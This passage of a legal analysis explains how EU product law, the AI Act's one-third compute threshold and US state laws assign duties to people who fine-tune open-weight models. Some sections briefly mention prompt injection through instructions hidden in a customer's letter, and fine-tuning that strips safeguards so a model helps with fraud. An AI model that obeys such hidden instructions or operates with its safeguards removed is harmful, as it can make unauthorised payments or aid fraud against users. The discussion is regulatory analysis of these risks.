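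**Donations.** Under Recital 15, accepting donations above the cost of a product can be a sign of commercial activity, but accepting them without intending to make a profit is not commercial. The final guidance clarifies that a donation link is not evidence of a profit motive, even if it brings in more than the software costs. The exception is a donation that works like a price, as in the draft guidance's examples, where publishers give current releases or guaranteed security fixes only to donors.

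**Outside funding.** If an insurer pays a developer to fine-tune a model and the developer publishes the result, the payment alone does not make the model commercial. If the developer instead delivers the model privately to the insurer, the supply looks like an ordinary sale. Under the draft, a company that licenses source code to a single customer has placed that code on the market, even if the customer still has to adapt it.

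The exemption for non-profits that reinvest their earnings in their aims applies even if the software itself makes money. In the draft's example, the publisher of a free browser that earns income from search engine partnerships is a steward.

Under recital 16, a ministry or other public body that fine-tunes a model exclusively for its own use has not put it on the market.

### One model, published by an individual and by a company

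Suppose the developer in Lisbon who fine-tuned IBM's Granite on insurance letters puts the model online for free with a donation link, and a year later adds a paid edition with technical help. This example assumes that the new weights count as software and that the release qualifies as open-source. The table compares the developer with a company that does the same, and adds two variations.

| What the publisher does | Individual | Company |
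|---|---|---|
| Offers the model free, with a donation link | No duties | Steward, if it gives sustained support and the model is meant for commercial use; otherwise no duties |
| Adds a paid edition that includes technical help | Manufacturer of the paid edition only | Manufacturer of the paid edition, steward of the free one |
| Sells separate training instead, and keeps the model free | No duties | Same as for the free model alone |
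| Gives security fixes only to donors | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |

An individual developer has either no duties or a manufacturer's full duties, because only a legal person can be a steward. If the developer sets up a small company before selling anything, the company may have steward duties for the free model. These duties are light, but someone who incorporates for tax reasons is unlikely to expect them.

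The Act will usually not apply to a paid edition that gives customers only online access to a model on the developer's server because, as Orrick explains, it covers software that users install or otherwise run on their own systems. Remote processing is covered, however, when a downloaded product depends on it and the product's manufacturer is responsible for the remote software.

A developer who sells several sizes or compressed versions of the model may be selling several products. According to Orrick, the final guidance treats variants as distinct products if they differ in components, configuration or enabled functions. The developer can reuse the risk assessment and other paperwork for all of them if the differences do not affect security.

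Each version reaches the market once, when its publisher first offers the finished version commercially, and later downloads do not change that date. If the paid edition goes on sale in November 2027, a month before most of the Act applies, the main requirements would not cover a copy of that version downloaded in 2029, unless someone had substantially modified it in the meantime.

Calling the paid edition a "preview" would delay its conformity assessment only briefly. Under Recital 37, manufacturers may release unfinished software before that assessment, but only after a risk assessment and only for as long as they need to test it and collect feedback.

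### When a change makes someone the manufacturer

A substantial modification is a change made to a product after it reaches the market that either affects its compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters the purpose for which its maker assessed it. Under Article 21, an importer or distributor that makes such a change becomes the manufacturer. Article 22 applies the same rule to anyone else who makes such a change and then supplies the product commercially.

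Many fine-tuners will be manufacturers even if neither article applies. A company that fine-tunes Granite, renames it and sells it is a manufacturer because it has developed a product and marketed it under its own name. Orrick reports that a business that assembles components into a new product is likewise the manufacturer of that product.

The definition also seems to exclude changes to models that nobody has ever supplied commercially, since it requires the original product to have already been put on the market. The European Commission's draft is not entirely consistent on this, because it suggests that a business selling support for someone else's open-source software can put that software on the market by substantially modifying it, without mentioning whether the software was ever a commercial product.

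Articles 21 and 22 therefore matter most when a commercial model keeps its original name after the change, or when a reseller retrains the model inside a product that another company makes. The law firm CMS has such resellers in mind when it calls fine-tuning a "strong indicator" of substantial modification, but it gives no reasons, and the claim is too broad.

What counts is the effect of a change on cybersecurity risk, and its size is irrelevant. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the final guidance asks whether the change introduces new threats or attack scenarios, or makes an attack more likely or more harmful. Fine-tuning is a method, and its effects on risk vary enormously:

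- The Lisbon developer's training makes the model better at Portuguese insurance letters. If it remains a drafting assistant and is no easier to attack, the change is probably not substantial. Recital 39 generally treats adding a language to a user interface as minor, although retraining a model affects far more than its menus.
- An insurer retrains a drafting model to accept or reject claims without staff involvement. The model now has a different purpose. The draft guidance has a comparable case, in which an app for organising messages starts making automated decisions about them, and considers the change substantial.
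- A developer adds a small adapter that teaches the model to operate other programs. Instructions hidden in a customer's letter might now trigger a payment. This is a new attack scenario, and the change is probably substantial even though the original weights are untouched.
- A security team fine-tunes a model to ignore hidden instructions. If that is the only purpose and it works, the result resembles a security update, which recital 39 excludes.
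- A volunteer quantises the model. Nearly every number changes, but the purpose stays the same, and the risk usually does too.

Fine-tuning can also damage safeguards by accident. This matters under the Act if the safeguard protected the product's security, for instance by making the model refuse to reveal passwords. The Act's requirements concern cybersecurity, so a model does not breach them merely by becoming ruder or less accurate.

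CMS's view makes more sense as practical caution. Under Recital 38, it matters whether the original manufacturer foresaw the change in its risk assessment, and the draft guidance allows new features that the manufacturer had already assessed. A manufacturer updating its own model can easily check this, but an outside fine-tuner normally can't, because manufacturers don't have to publish their risk assessments. A developer who released a model for others to adapt will have foreseen fine-tuning in general, but is unlikely to have foreseen the particular dataset and use. A business that fine-tunes a commercial model and has no test results showing that the risk is unchanged would be wise to assume that it has changed.

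The consequences are limited in principle. According to Orrick, a modifier whose change does not affect the security of the whole product is responsible only for the modified parts and does not have to repeat tests on anything the change did not affect. For products from before December 2027, a substantial modification does not require anyone to make the entire product comply with the Act.

These limits suit ordinary software better than models. A programmer who replaces the login screen can identify the files that changed. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, so no part of the model is clearly the original manufacturer's. An adapter is a separate file, but loading it changes the output of the whole model. Fine-tuners who become manufacturers will probably have to answer for the whole model's behaviour.

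### Claims for damage

National authorities enforce the Cyber Resilience Act, whereas the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets injured people sue in national courts without having to prove that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* give the date as 9 December, but a correction published in May 2026 changed it to 8 December.

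The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes at all. It does not cover pure financial loss, so if the Lisbon model causes an insurer to reject a valid claim, the customer will have to rely on other law. A product liability case is much more likely to involve a model that gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine.

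The directive expressly treats software as a product. According to recital 13, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, this applies whether people install the software or use it through the cloud, and developers include providers of AI systems. An online service that would usually fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act can therefore lead to a claim under the directive. Recital 13 excludes information, such as the content of e-books, and "the mere source code of software".

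Bare weights are again hard to classify. They resemble information because they are the content of a file, but nobody reads them as they would an e-book. The directive counts digital manufacturing files, such as designs for a 3D printer, as products. Those files are data that control a machine, which supports including weights too. However, lawmakers named manufacturing files in the directive but not weights.

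### The open-source exclusion

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's first proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act used the same words, but lawmakers dropped them from that Act and kept them in the directive. Because of the "or", a literal reading might exempt a hobby project even after its author began to sell it. A court is unlikely to accept that reading, because the directive's other rules depend on whether supply is commercial.

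The individual in Lisbon should be safe while the model is free and qualifies as open-source software. The paid edition would lose that protection. A free edition might lose it too if users provide personal data in exchange. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from a privacy professionals' association, notes that such an exchange can count as commercial. Other cases are less certain because the directive's list of definitions does not include open-source software. The Commission's guidance on donations, editions and support applies only to the Cyber Resilience Act, so courts may draw on it here but do not have to.

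### Companies that build models into products

Suppose a company builds a free fine-tuned model into an app that explains medicine leaflets, and a user falls ill after the app gives them the wrong dose. Under Article 8 of the directive, the company is liable for the defective product, even if the defect is in a component that it chose to integrate, such as a model made by a volunteer. A component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible", so this liability does not depend on whether weights are software.

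The volunteer has a defence, because a manufacturer who never placed a product on the market or put it into service is not liable. If the fine-tuner sold the model to the company, both may be liable, and the user can claim the full amount from either. Whoever pays can try to recover a share from the other.

The standard "as is" disclaimer in an open-source licence does not protect a developer against claims from an injured user, because Article 15 prevents contracts from limiting liability to victims. However, if a micro or small enterprise supplies a software component and its business customer waives recourse in their contract, the customer cannot pass the cost of a claim back to it. This waiver may be the most valuable term in the contract for a one-person fine-tuning business.

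### Fine-tuners as liable manufacturers

The directive also treats a person as the manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it commercially or put it into service. The relevant safety rules determine what counts as substantial, so the Cyber Resilience Act's definition will often apply. If those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee and creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one.

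Under the directive too, many fine-tuners will be manufacturers simply because they developed a product or put their name on it. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive also includes people who make a product for their own use. A private clinic that fine-tunes a model and uses it to advise patients may be liable as a manufacturer even if it never shares the weights.

The phrase "outside the manufacturer's control" is hard to apply to open-weight models. A product remains within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" someone else's modification, and an open-source licence gives everyone permission to modify. If that permission counted as consent, a company that released a model commercially might be liable for defects that other people introduced. General permission is probably not consent to a specific change, but no court has decided this yet.

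A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. Fine-tuners will find this as difficult as limiting their duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. To show that a wrong dose came from Granite and not from their fine-tuning, they would at least need to run the same question through the original model. They should keep a copy of the exact version they started from, along with their training data and test results.

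Those records may also be important in court, because once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to do so. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act can help a claimant win. Courts must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Large neural networks could easily meet the complexity condition. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

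A commercial publisher can be liable for a model's defects long after releasing it. Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that arise after a product reaches the market, unless the defect comes from a lack of necessary safety updates that they were able to supply. The publisher of an open-weight model can always upload a corrected version, though it can't make anyone install it. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally expires after ten years.

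## When fine-tuning makes someone a model provider

As the European Commission interprets the AI Act, a fine-tuner's duties depend mainly on how much computation the fine-tuning used, whereas the treatment of a modification under the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive depends on how it affects the product.

The relevant part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The provider of such a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Supplying it free also counts if done in the course of a commercial activity. Recital 97 mentions that people may fine-tune these models "into new models", but the Act does not specify how large a change makes the fine-tuner a provider.

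The only official answer is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. But only the Commission enforces the rules for model providers, and it will base its enforcement on its own interpretation, so fine-tuners have good reason to follow the guidelines.

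### The one-third threshold

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause, for example to public health or security.

It is hard to tell from a set of weights whether a change is significant, so the Commission added a numerical indicator. The modifier counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. Computing is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The Commission also generally regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images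 or video from text. The Act itself presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is advanced enough to pose systemic risk.

The Commission calls the one-third threshold an "indicative criterion", which leaves some room for exceptions. In a separate Q&A, it is more categorical, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one third. A fine-tuner below the threshold can therefore expect the Commission not to treat them as a provider. But a court would start from the Act, and could decide that a modification below the threshold had changed the model drastically enough to produce a new one.

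The test applies only to people acting independently of the original developer. If the developer continues training its own model, or pays someone else to do so, the Commission treats the result as the same model at a later stage of its life. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service, it can be unclear which of them is the modifier, so the Commission looks at who controls the weights. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model has their own copy, so there is rarely any doubt that they are the modifier.

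### The calculation

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model.

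A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Full fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens, a large project for most companies, uses 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the threshold.

| Tokens used to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model | Compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|
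| 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | Far below every threshold |
| 79 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 | Reaches the fallback threshold, which applies if the original compute is unknown |
| 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | Reaches one third of the original compute |

Full fine-tuning involves the same parameters as the original training, so P cancels out and the threshold is a third of the original number of tokens. If the developer in Lisbon starts from a model trained on 12 trillion tokens, the threshold is 4 trillion. A collection of 100,000 insurance letters, at 500 tokens each, contains 50 million tokens. Three passes count as 150 million, because the Commission counts a token each time the model trains on it. The developer would need to do about 27,000 times as much training to become a provider.

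The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, which multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of its examples assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, runs at half that speed. At that rate, fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens takes about 240 chip-hours. Reaching the one-third threshold takes about 1.2 million chip-hours, or 1,000 chips running for seven weeks. Either kind of estimate may be off by up to 30%.

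The Commission first proposed a much lower threshold in its preliminary guidelines of April 2025. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) summarises that proposal, which was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for every general-purpose model without systemic risk. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is about 8 billion tokens, which a well-funded company could easily exceed. The final version raised the threshold for this model more than 600-fold.

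The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Under a fixed threshold, a company that trained a large model on a given archive might become a provider while a competitor that trained a small model on the same archive did not.

### When nobody knows the original compute

A fine-tuner may not know how much computing the original developer used. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but many developers do not reveal the number of training tokens. The Act does not guarantee that fine-tuners will be told the amount of computing either. The European Commission says providers must include computational resources in the documentation they keep for authorities, but does not mention them in its description of the documentation for companies that build on the model.

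If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model becomes a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this is 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Few people fine-tune on that much data to change a model's style or teach it a narrow task, but a company that trains a model to work in another language, or on a large archive, might.

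If the original model poses systemic risk, the fallback threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A modifier would reach it by training a 70-billion-parameter model on 7.9 trillion tokens, or a larger model on fewer.

Both fallbacks assume that the original developer used only the minimum compute for its category, so they are normally stricter than the true threshold. Fine-tuners therefore have a reason to search technical reports for a token count before they start, and to record what they find. If the developer keeps that figure secret, fine-tuners can end up with legal duties they would not otherwise have.

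### Adapters, merges and other awkward cases

An adapter may contain less than one per cent as many numbers as the original model, but training it does not take proportionately less compute, because each token still has to pass through the entire model. The fine-tuner skips calculating corrections to the original weights, which reduces the six operations per parameter to about four. On that estimate, an adapter for the 70-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold at about 7.5 trillion tokens. The volunteer who makes 4-bit copies normally does no training, and so stays far below the threshold.

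Many of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, P in the formula should be roughly the number of active parameters, which can be a small fraction of the advertised size.

The computing used in reinforcement learning is harder to count. In this training, a model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Producing the answers can take more computing than adjusting the weights. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only computing that contributes directly to changes in the weights, and it is unclear whether this includes producing the answers. For models that may pose systemic risk, the Commission also counts computing used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer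 later discards.

The Commission treats distillation, which trains one model on another's output, more generously. It does not count the computing used to train the model that supplied the output. A fine-tuner could therefore make a model much more capable by training it on a stronger model's output and still stay far below the one-third threshold.

Merging fits the test worst. It takes so little computing that someone who merges models would seem never to become a provider. But when the Commission decides whether a merged model is presumed to pose systemic risk, it adds up the computing used to produce all the weights that went into it. Two separately trained models of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP each would total 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. The merged model would exceed the systemic-risk threshold even though neither original did and it might be no more capable than either.

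The guidelines do not settle whether the compute used to train the second model in a merge also counts as "used for the modification". If it does, a hobbyist merging models on a laptop could become the provider of a systemic-risk model, which the Commission is very unlikely to have intended. The question should rarely matter, since most merges combine descendants of the same base model, and it would make little sense to count that base twice.

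### What a new provider has to do

A modifier who crosses the threshold has duties only if they also place the new model on the EU market. They can do this by uploading it to a public repository or offering it through an online service. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that retrained a model on a huge scale could therefore be a provider without sharing the weights.

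The new provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has four main duties under Article 53:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build the model into their own systems
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there under Article 54. An open-source release can remove some of these obligations.

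Recital 109 limits a modifier's obligations to the modification. In the Commission's interpretation, the new provider documents only their own changes, and their copyright policy and training-data summary cover only the data they used. This is much better for fine-tuners than product law, under which they may have to answer for the whole model's behaviour. Someone who trained a model on 5 trillion extra tokens should know where those tokens came from, even if the original developer never revealed its sources.

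If the original model posed systemic risk, a modifier who crosses the threshold takes on the additional duties in Articles 52 and 55: notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft and attack. The Commission's final guidelines do not restrict these duties to the modification, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the preliminary version made clear that they extended further. This has a practical reason: testing only the changes would reveal little about the risks of a model that keeps its original abilities.

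The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the project will reach it, which may happen before training begins. They can argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards are not enough to show that the risk is absent, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing it.

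A company can also become a provider without changing the model's weights. If the original developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its distribution and use within the EU, a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider. Anyone choosing a base model should therefore check its licence for geographical restrictions.

### Is compute a good measure?

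The European Commission chose a high threshold mainly to protect innovation. It says most fine-tuning and minor adaptation should create no provider duties, so that developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. It also wanted a figure that people could estimate fairly easily. It admits in the guidelines that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and that few modifications may currently cross the threshold. It expects more to do so as people spend more on modifying models.

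*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) weighs the same considerations. A compute threshold is relatively easy to apply and tends to pick out the developers with the most resources. But any particular number is somewhat arbitrary, and a developer can stop just below it or restructure the training to use less compute. Most importantly, the threshold misses changes that use little compute but increase risk, such as small amounts of fine-tuning that can weaken a model's safeguards.

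This last objection is strong when the original model poses systemic risk, because the provider of such a model has to test for danger and reduce it. It is weaker for other models. If someone removed the safeguards from an ordinary model and the Commission classed them as its provider, their duties would mostly concern documentation and copyright, and publishing a summary of the training data would do little to protect a victim of fraud. Compute is a reasonably good trigger for those duties, since training that uses a lot of compute normally uses a lot of data.

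The relative threshold also has odd results for models trained with the most compute. If the original training took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company could spend 1.5 × 10^25 on further training and remain below one third. That is more than the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained from scratch. A company that did not know the original figure would have to use the fallback of 3.3 × 10^24 and would become a provider after much less training. Two companies could therefore make equally risky changes, and only the one that lacked the original figure would become a provider.

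A series of modifications can have a similar effect. Suppose five developers each take the previous one's model and train it further, using 30% of the original model's training compute. The additional training then totals 1.5 times the original compute, yet none of the five has crossed the threshold. The Granite family on Hugging Face already has five generations, although its members use far less compute than in this example.

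The preliminary guidelines had a second test that would have caught some of these cases: a modifier would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original training and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The final guidelines do not include this test for modifiers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that fine-tuning probably counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold under the Act. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the threshold after a modification that used 2% of its original training compute, without anyone being clearly responsible for it as a systemic-risk model.

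*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes an alternative to measuring compute, proposed by Hacker and Holweg, that classifies modifications by type. Minor fine-tuning and changes to a model's standing instructions would be insubstantial, while extensive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking would be substantial. This would cover deliberate attacks on safeguards, but also many harmless projects, because reinforcement learning is a common way to make a model more useful. Somebody would also still have to decide how much fine-tuning is "minor".

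Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's research service, suggest measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* considers comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions, as well as indirect measures such as the compute and data used to make the change. According to the European Commission (2025), the series of studies that includes this one informed the guidelines, so the Commission chose to measure compute although it knew of a more direct approach.

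A behavioural test would require the Lisbon developer to pay for an evaluation of both models just to find out whether any duties applied. The results could also be misleading, because a model fine-tuned to write Portuguese insurance letters may answer thousands of test questions differently without being any more dangerous. For most fine-tuners, the compute threshold is the better first filter. A second test could cover only dangerous abilities and missing safeguards, and only in models derived from the most advanced ones. This would fill the most serious gap without affecting many people.

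### Who answers for a harmful change below the threshold

Suppose someone fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on a few thousand examples until it stops refusing to help with fraud, then publishes the weights. Under the Commission's test, that person is not a provider. The original developer is still the provider of the original model but may already have done all the paperwork for it. Because the model is not presumed to pose systemic risk, the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require either of them to assess the altered version's risks.

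If the original model does pose systemic risk, its developer has to assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. The Commission partly justifies the one-third threshold by saying the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies the developer should foresee smaller ones, including attempts to remove safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model has to do most of that work before release.

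Whoever builds the altered model into an AI system may also have obligations, because the AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which combine a model with other components such as a user interface. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, notes that repurposing a system can move it into the Act's high-risk category. An insurer that uses a fine-tuned drafting model to price life insurance could therefore incur duties, however little computing the fine-tuning took.

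According to 高 (2026), in the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, recent amendments delayed those duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The same amendments banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. The ban has no compute threshold, so it covers an app built on a model that was altered with little compute. Someone who uploads only an adapter made to generate such material might argue that they have supplied part of a model and not a system. Even if that argument succeeded, they could still face prosecution under national criminal law.

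The guidelines concern only the AI Act and have no effect on claims for compensation. A fine-tuner whose compute is far below the one-third threshold can still be the manufacturer of a defective product under the Product Liability Directive.

### California and New York

California's legislature tried to deal with small modifications more directly in SB 1047, a safety bill for very large models that it passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model would have become a developer with their own safety duties if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

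Below those figures, the bill treated the result as a derivative of the original model. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model whose derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty attack. This would have filled the gap that the EU's approach leaves, but it would have considerably hindered open release. Developers and researchers objected that nobody can predict everything strangers might do with published weights, and that companies would keep their models closed as a result. In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill's reliance on size, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

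California then adopted a narrower law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, again those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and relies mainly on transparency and incident reporting. It has no separate threshold for fine-tuners. The operations counted toward the threshold include those used for the original training and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

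The law is not entirely clear about how the threshold applies when one company fine-tunes another's model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, the fine-tuner's own computing must exceed 10^26 operations, so a company that adds a little training to another company's frontier model has no duties. But if a company adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^25, the total exceeds 10^26, and the state could argue that the original training counts because the law includes it in the model's total.

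New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same figure of 10^26 operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). All frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The law broadly follows California's approach, so New York will probably treat fine-tuners similarly.

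| Rules | When a modifier takes on a developer's or provider's duties | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on the AI Act | More than a third of the original model's training compute | Non-binding interpretation of a binding law |
| California SB 1047 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million, spent on a covered model | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | No separate threshold; more than 10^26 operations, probably counting only the modifier's own | In force since January 2026 |
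| New York RAISE Act | Probably the same as SB 53 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

These state laws will affect hardly any fine-tuners. Reaching 10^26 operations with the 70-billion-parameter model would take nearly sixteen times as much computing as its original training. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by a Washington think tank, describes all three states' laws as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three revives SB 1047's proposal to hold the original developer responsible for other people's small changes.

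New York opened the registration portal for its RAISE Act on 10 November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

### Revision and enforcement in the EU

The European Commission does not appear to have revised the one-third threshold. Its official page for the guidelines lists only the version of 18 July 2025. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 dealt with other matters, such as supervising systems whose makers also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, and may amend or withdraw them. It raised its threshold for general-purpose models tenfold between April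 and July 2025, so a company planning a months-long training run should not assume that the current figures are permanent.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers, demand access to their models and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It adopted detailed procedural rules on 20 July (Sorainen, *European Legal Update*, 2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler interprets the requests as a sign that the office expects providers to have their documentation ready.

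Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received information requests from the European Commission. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu put the number of providers with models above 10^25 FLOP at eleven, so the Commission is probably also questioning companies whose models pose no systemic risk. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients. It is therefore unknown whether any of them became a provider by modifying someone else's model. The most likely candidates are companies that retrain large Chinese models and release them under their own names.

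On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded to incidents involving OpenAI's agents by telling journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission could order a fine-tuner who had crossed the threshold to recall a model, but the fine-tuner could withdraw only the copies they still controlled.

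## What the AI Act's open-source exemptions remove and what they leave

The developer in Lisbon is far below the one-third threshold, so it has no duties as a model provider for an exemption to remove. Suppose a company in Warsaw trains an open-weight model on trillions of extra tokens of Central European text, crosses the threshold and publishes the new weights. It is now the provider of a general-purpose model, and its duties depend partly on the licence it chooses and sometimes on the licence of the original model.

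The AI Act has one open-source exemption for general-purpose models and another for AI systems. The exemption for models removes some paperwork. The exemption for systems covers very little once its exceptions are applied, although it looks much broader than the one for models.

Some publishers do not need the open-source exemptions because the Act's rules do not cover them. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the rules apply to a provider only if it supplies the model commercially. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, calls the limits of commercial activity under the Act "a somewhat open question". It suggests that authorities may borrow from the Cyber Resilience Act, which treats unmonetised open-source software as non-commercial. A university laboratory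 or a hobbyist is therefore probably exempt. The Warsaw company should assume that the rules apply to it, because it publishes models to attract customers.

### The conditions for models

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) contain two conditions, and the Commission takes a third from recital 103:

1. The provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence.
2. The provider publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.
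3. The provider does not monetise the model.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the licence must let everyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It can require attribution, or require people to share their own versions on the same terms. It can also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software, by contrast, allows no restrictions on the field of use. Publishers may also verify users for security reasons, so a model with gated downloads can qualify under the AI Act even though it may not count as "openly shared" under the Cyber Resilience Act.

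The published information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a developer needs to build it into a system. Many model cards on Hugging Face are too short to cover all of this. If the Warsaw company's card contained only "fine-tuned on Polish text", the company would probably lose the exemption, whatever licence it used.

### Apache, Llama and Kimi K3

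According to the Hugging Face guide, Apache 2.0 and MIT are likely to qualify, and so is OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for models. The guide classes OLMo 2, an openly licensed language model, as partly exempt and Meta's Llama 3-8B as not exempt.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* require a company to request a separate licence if its products had more than 700 million monthly users just before the model's release. Very few companies are that large, and growing past the limit later does not trigger the clause. But the Commission lists user thresholds among the terms that disqualify a licence, regardless of how many companies they affect.

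Meta also makes its use policy part of the licence. Some of the policy's bans might pass the Commission's safety test, but the ban on generating fake reviews would be harder to justify on that basis. More seriously, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people domiciled in the EU and companies based there. The Lisbon developer therefore has no licence to fine-tune these models. A company based elsewhere may still build one into a product for EU users, so the restriction is probably not the clear exclusion of the EU market that would make that company the model's provider.

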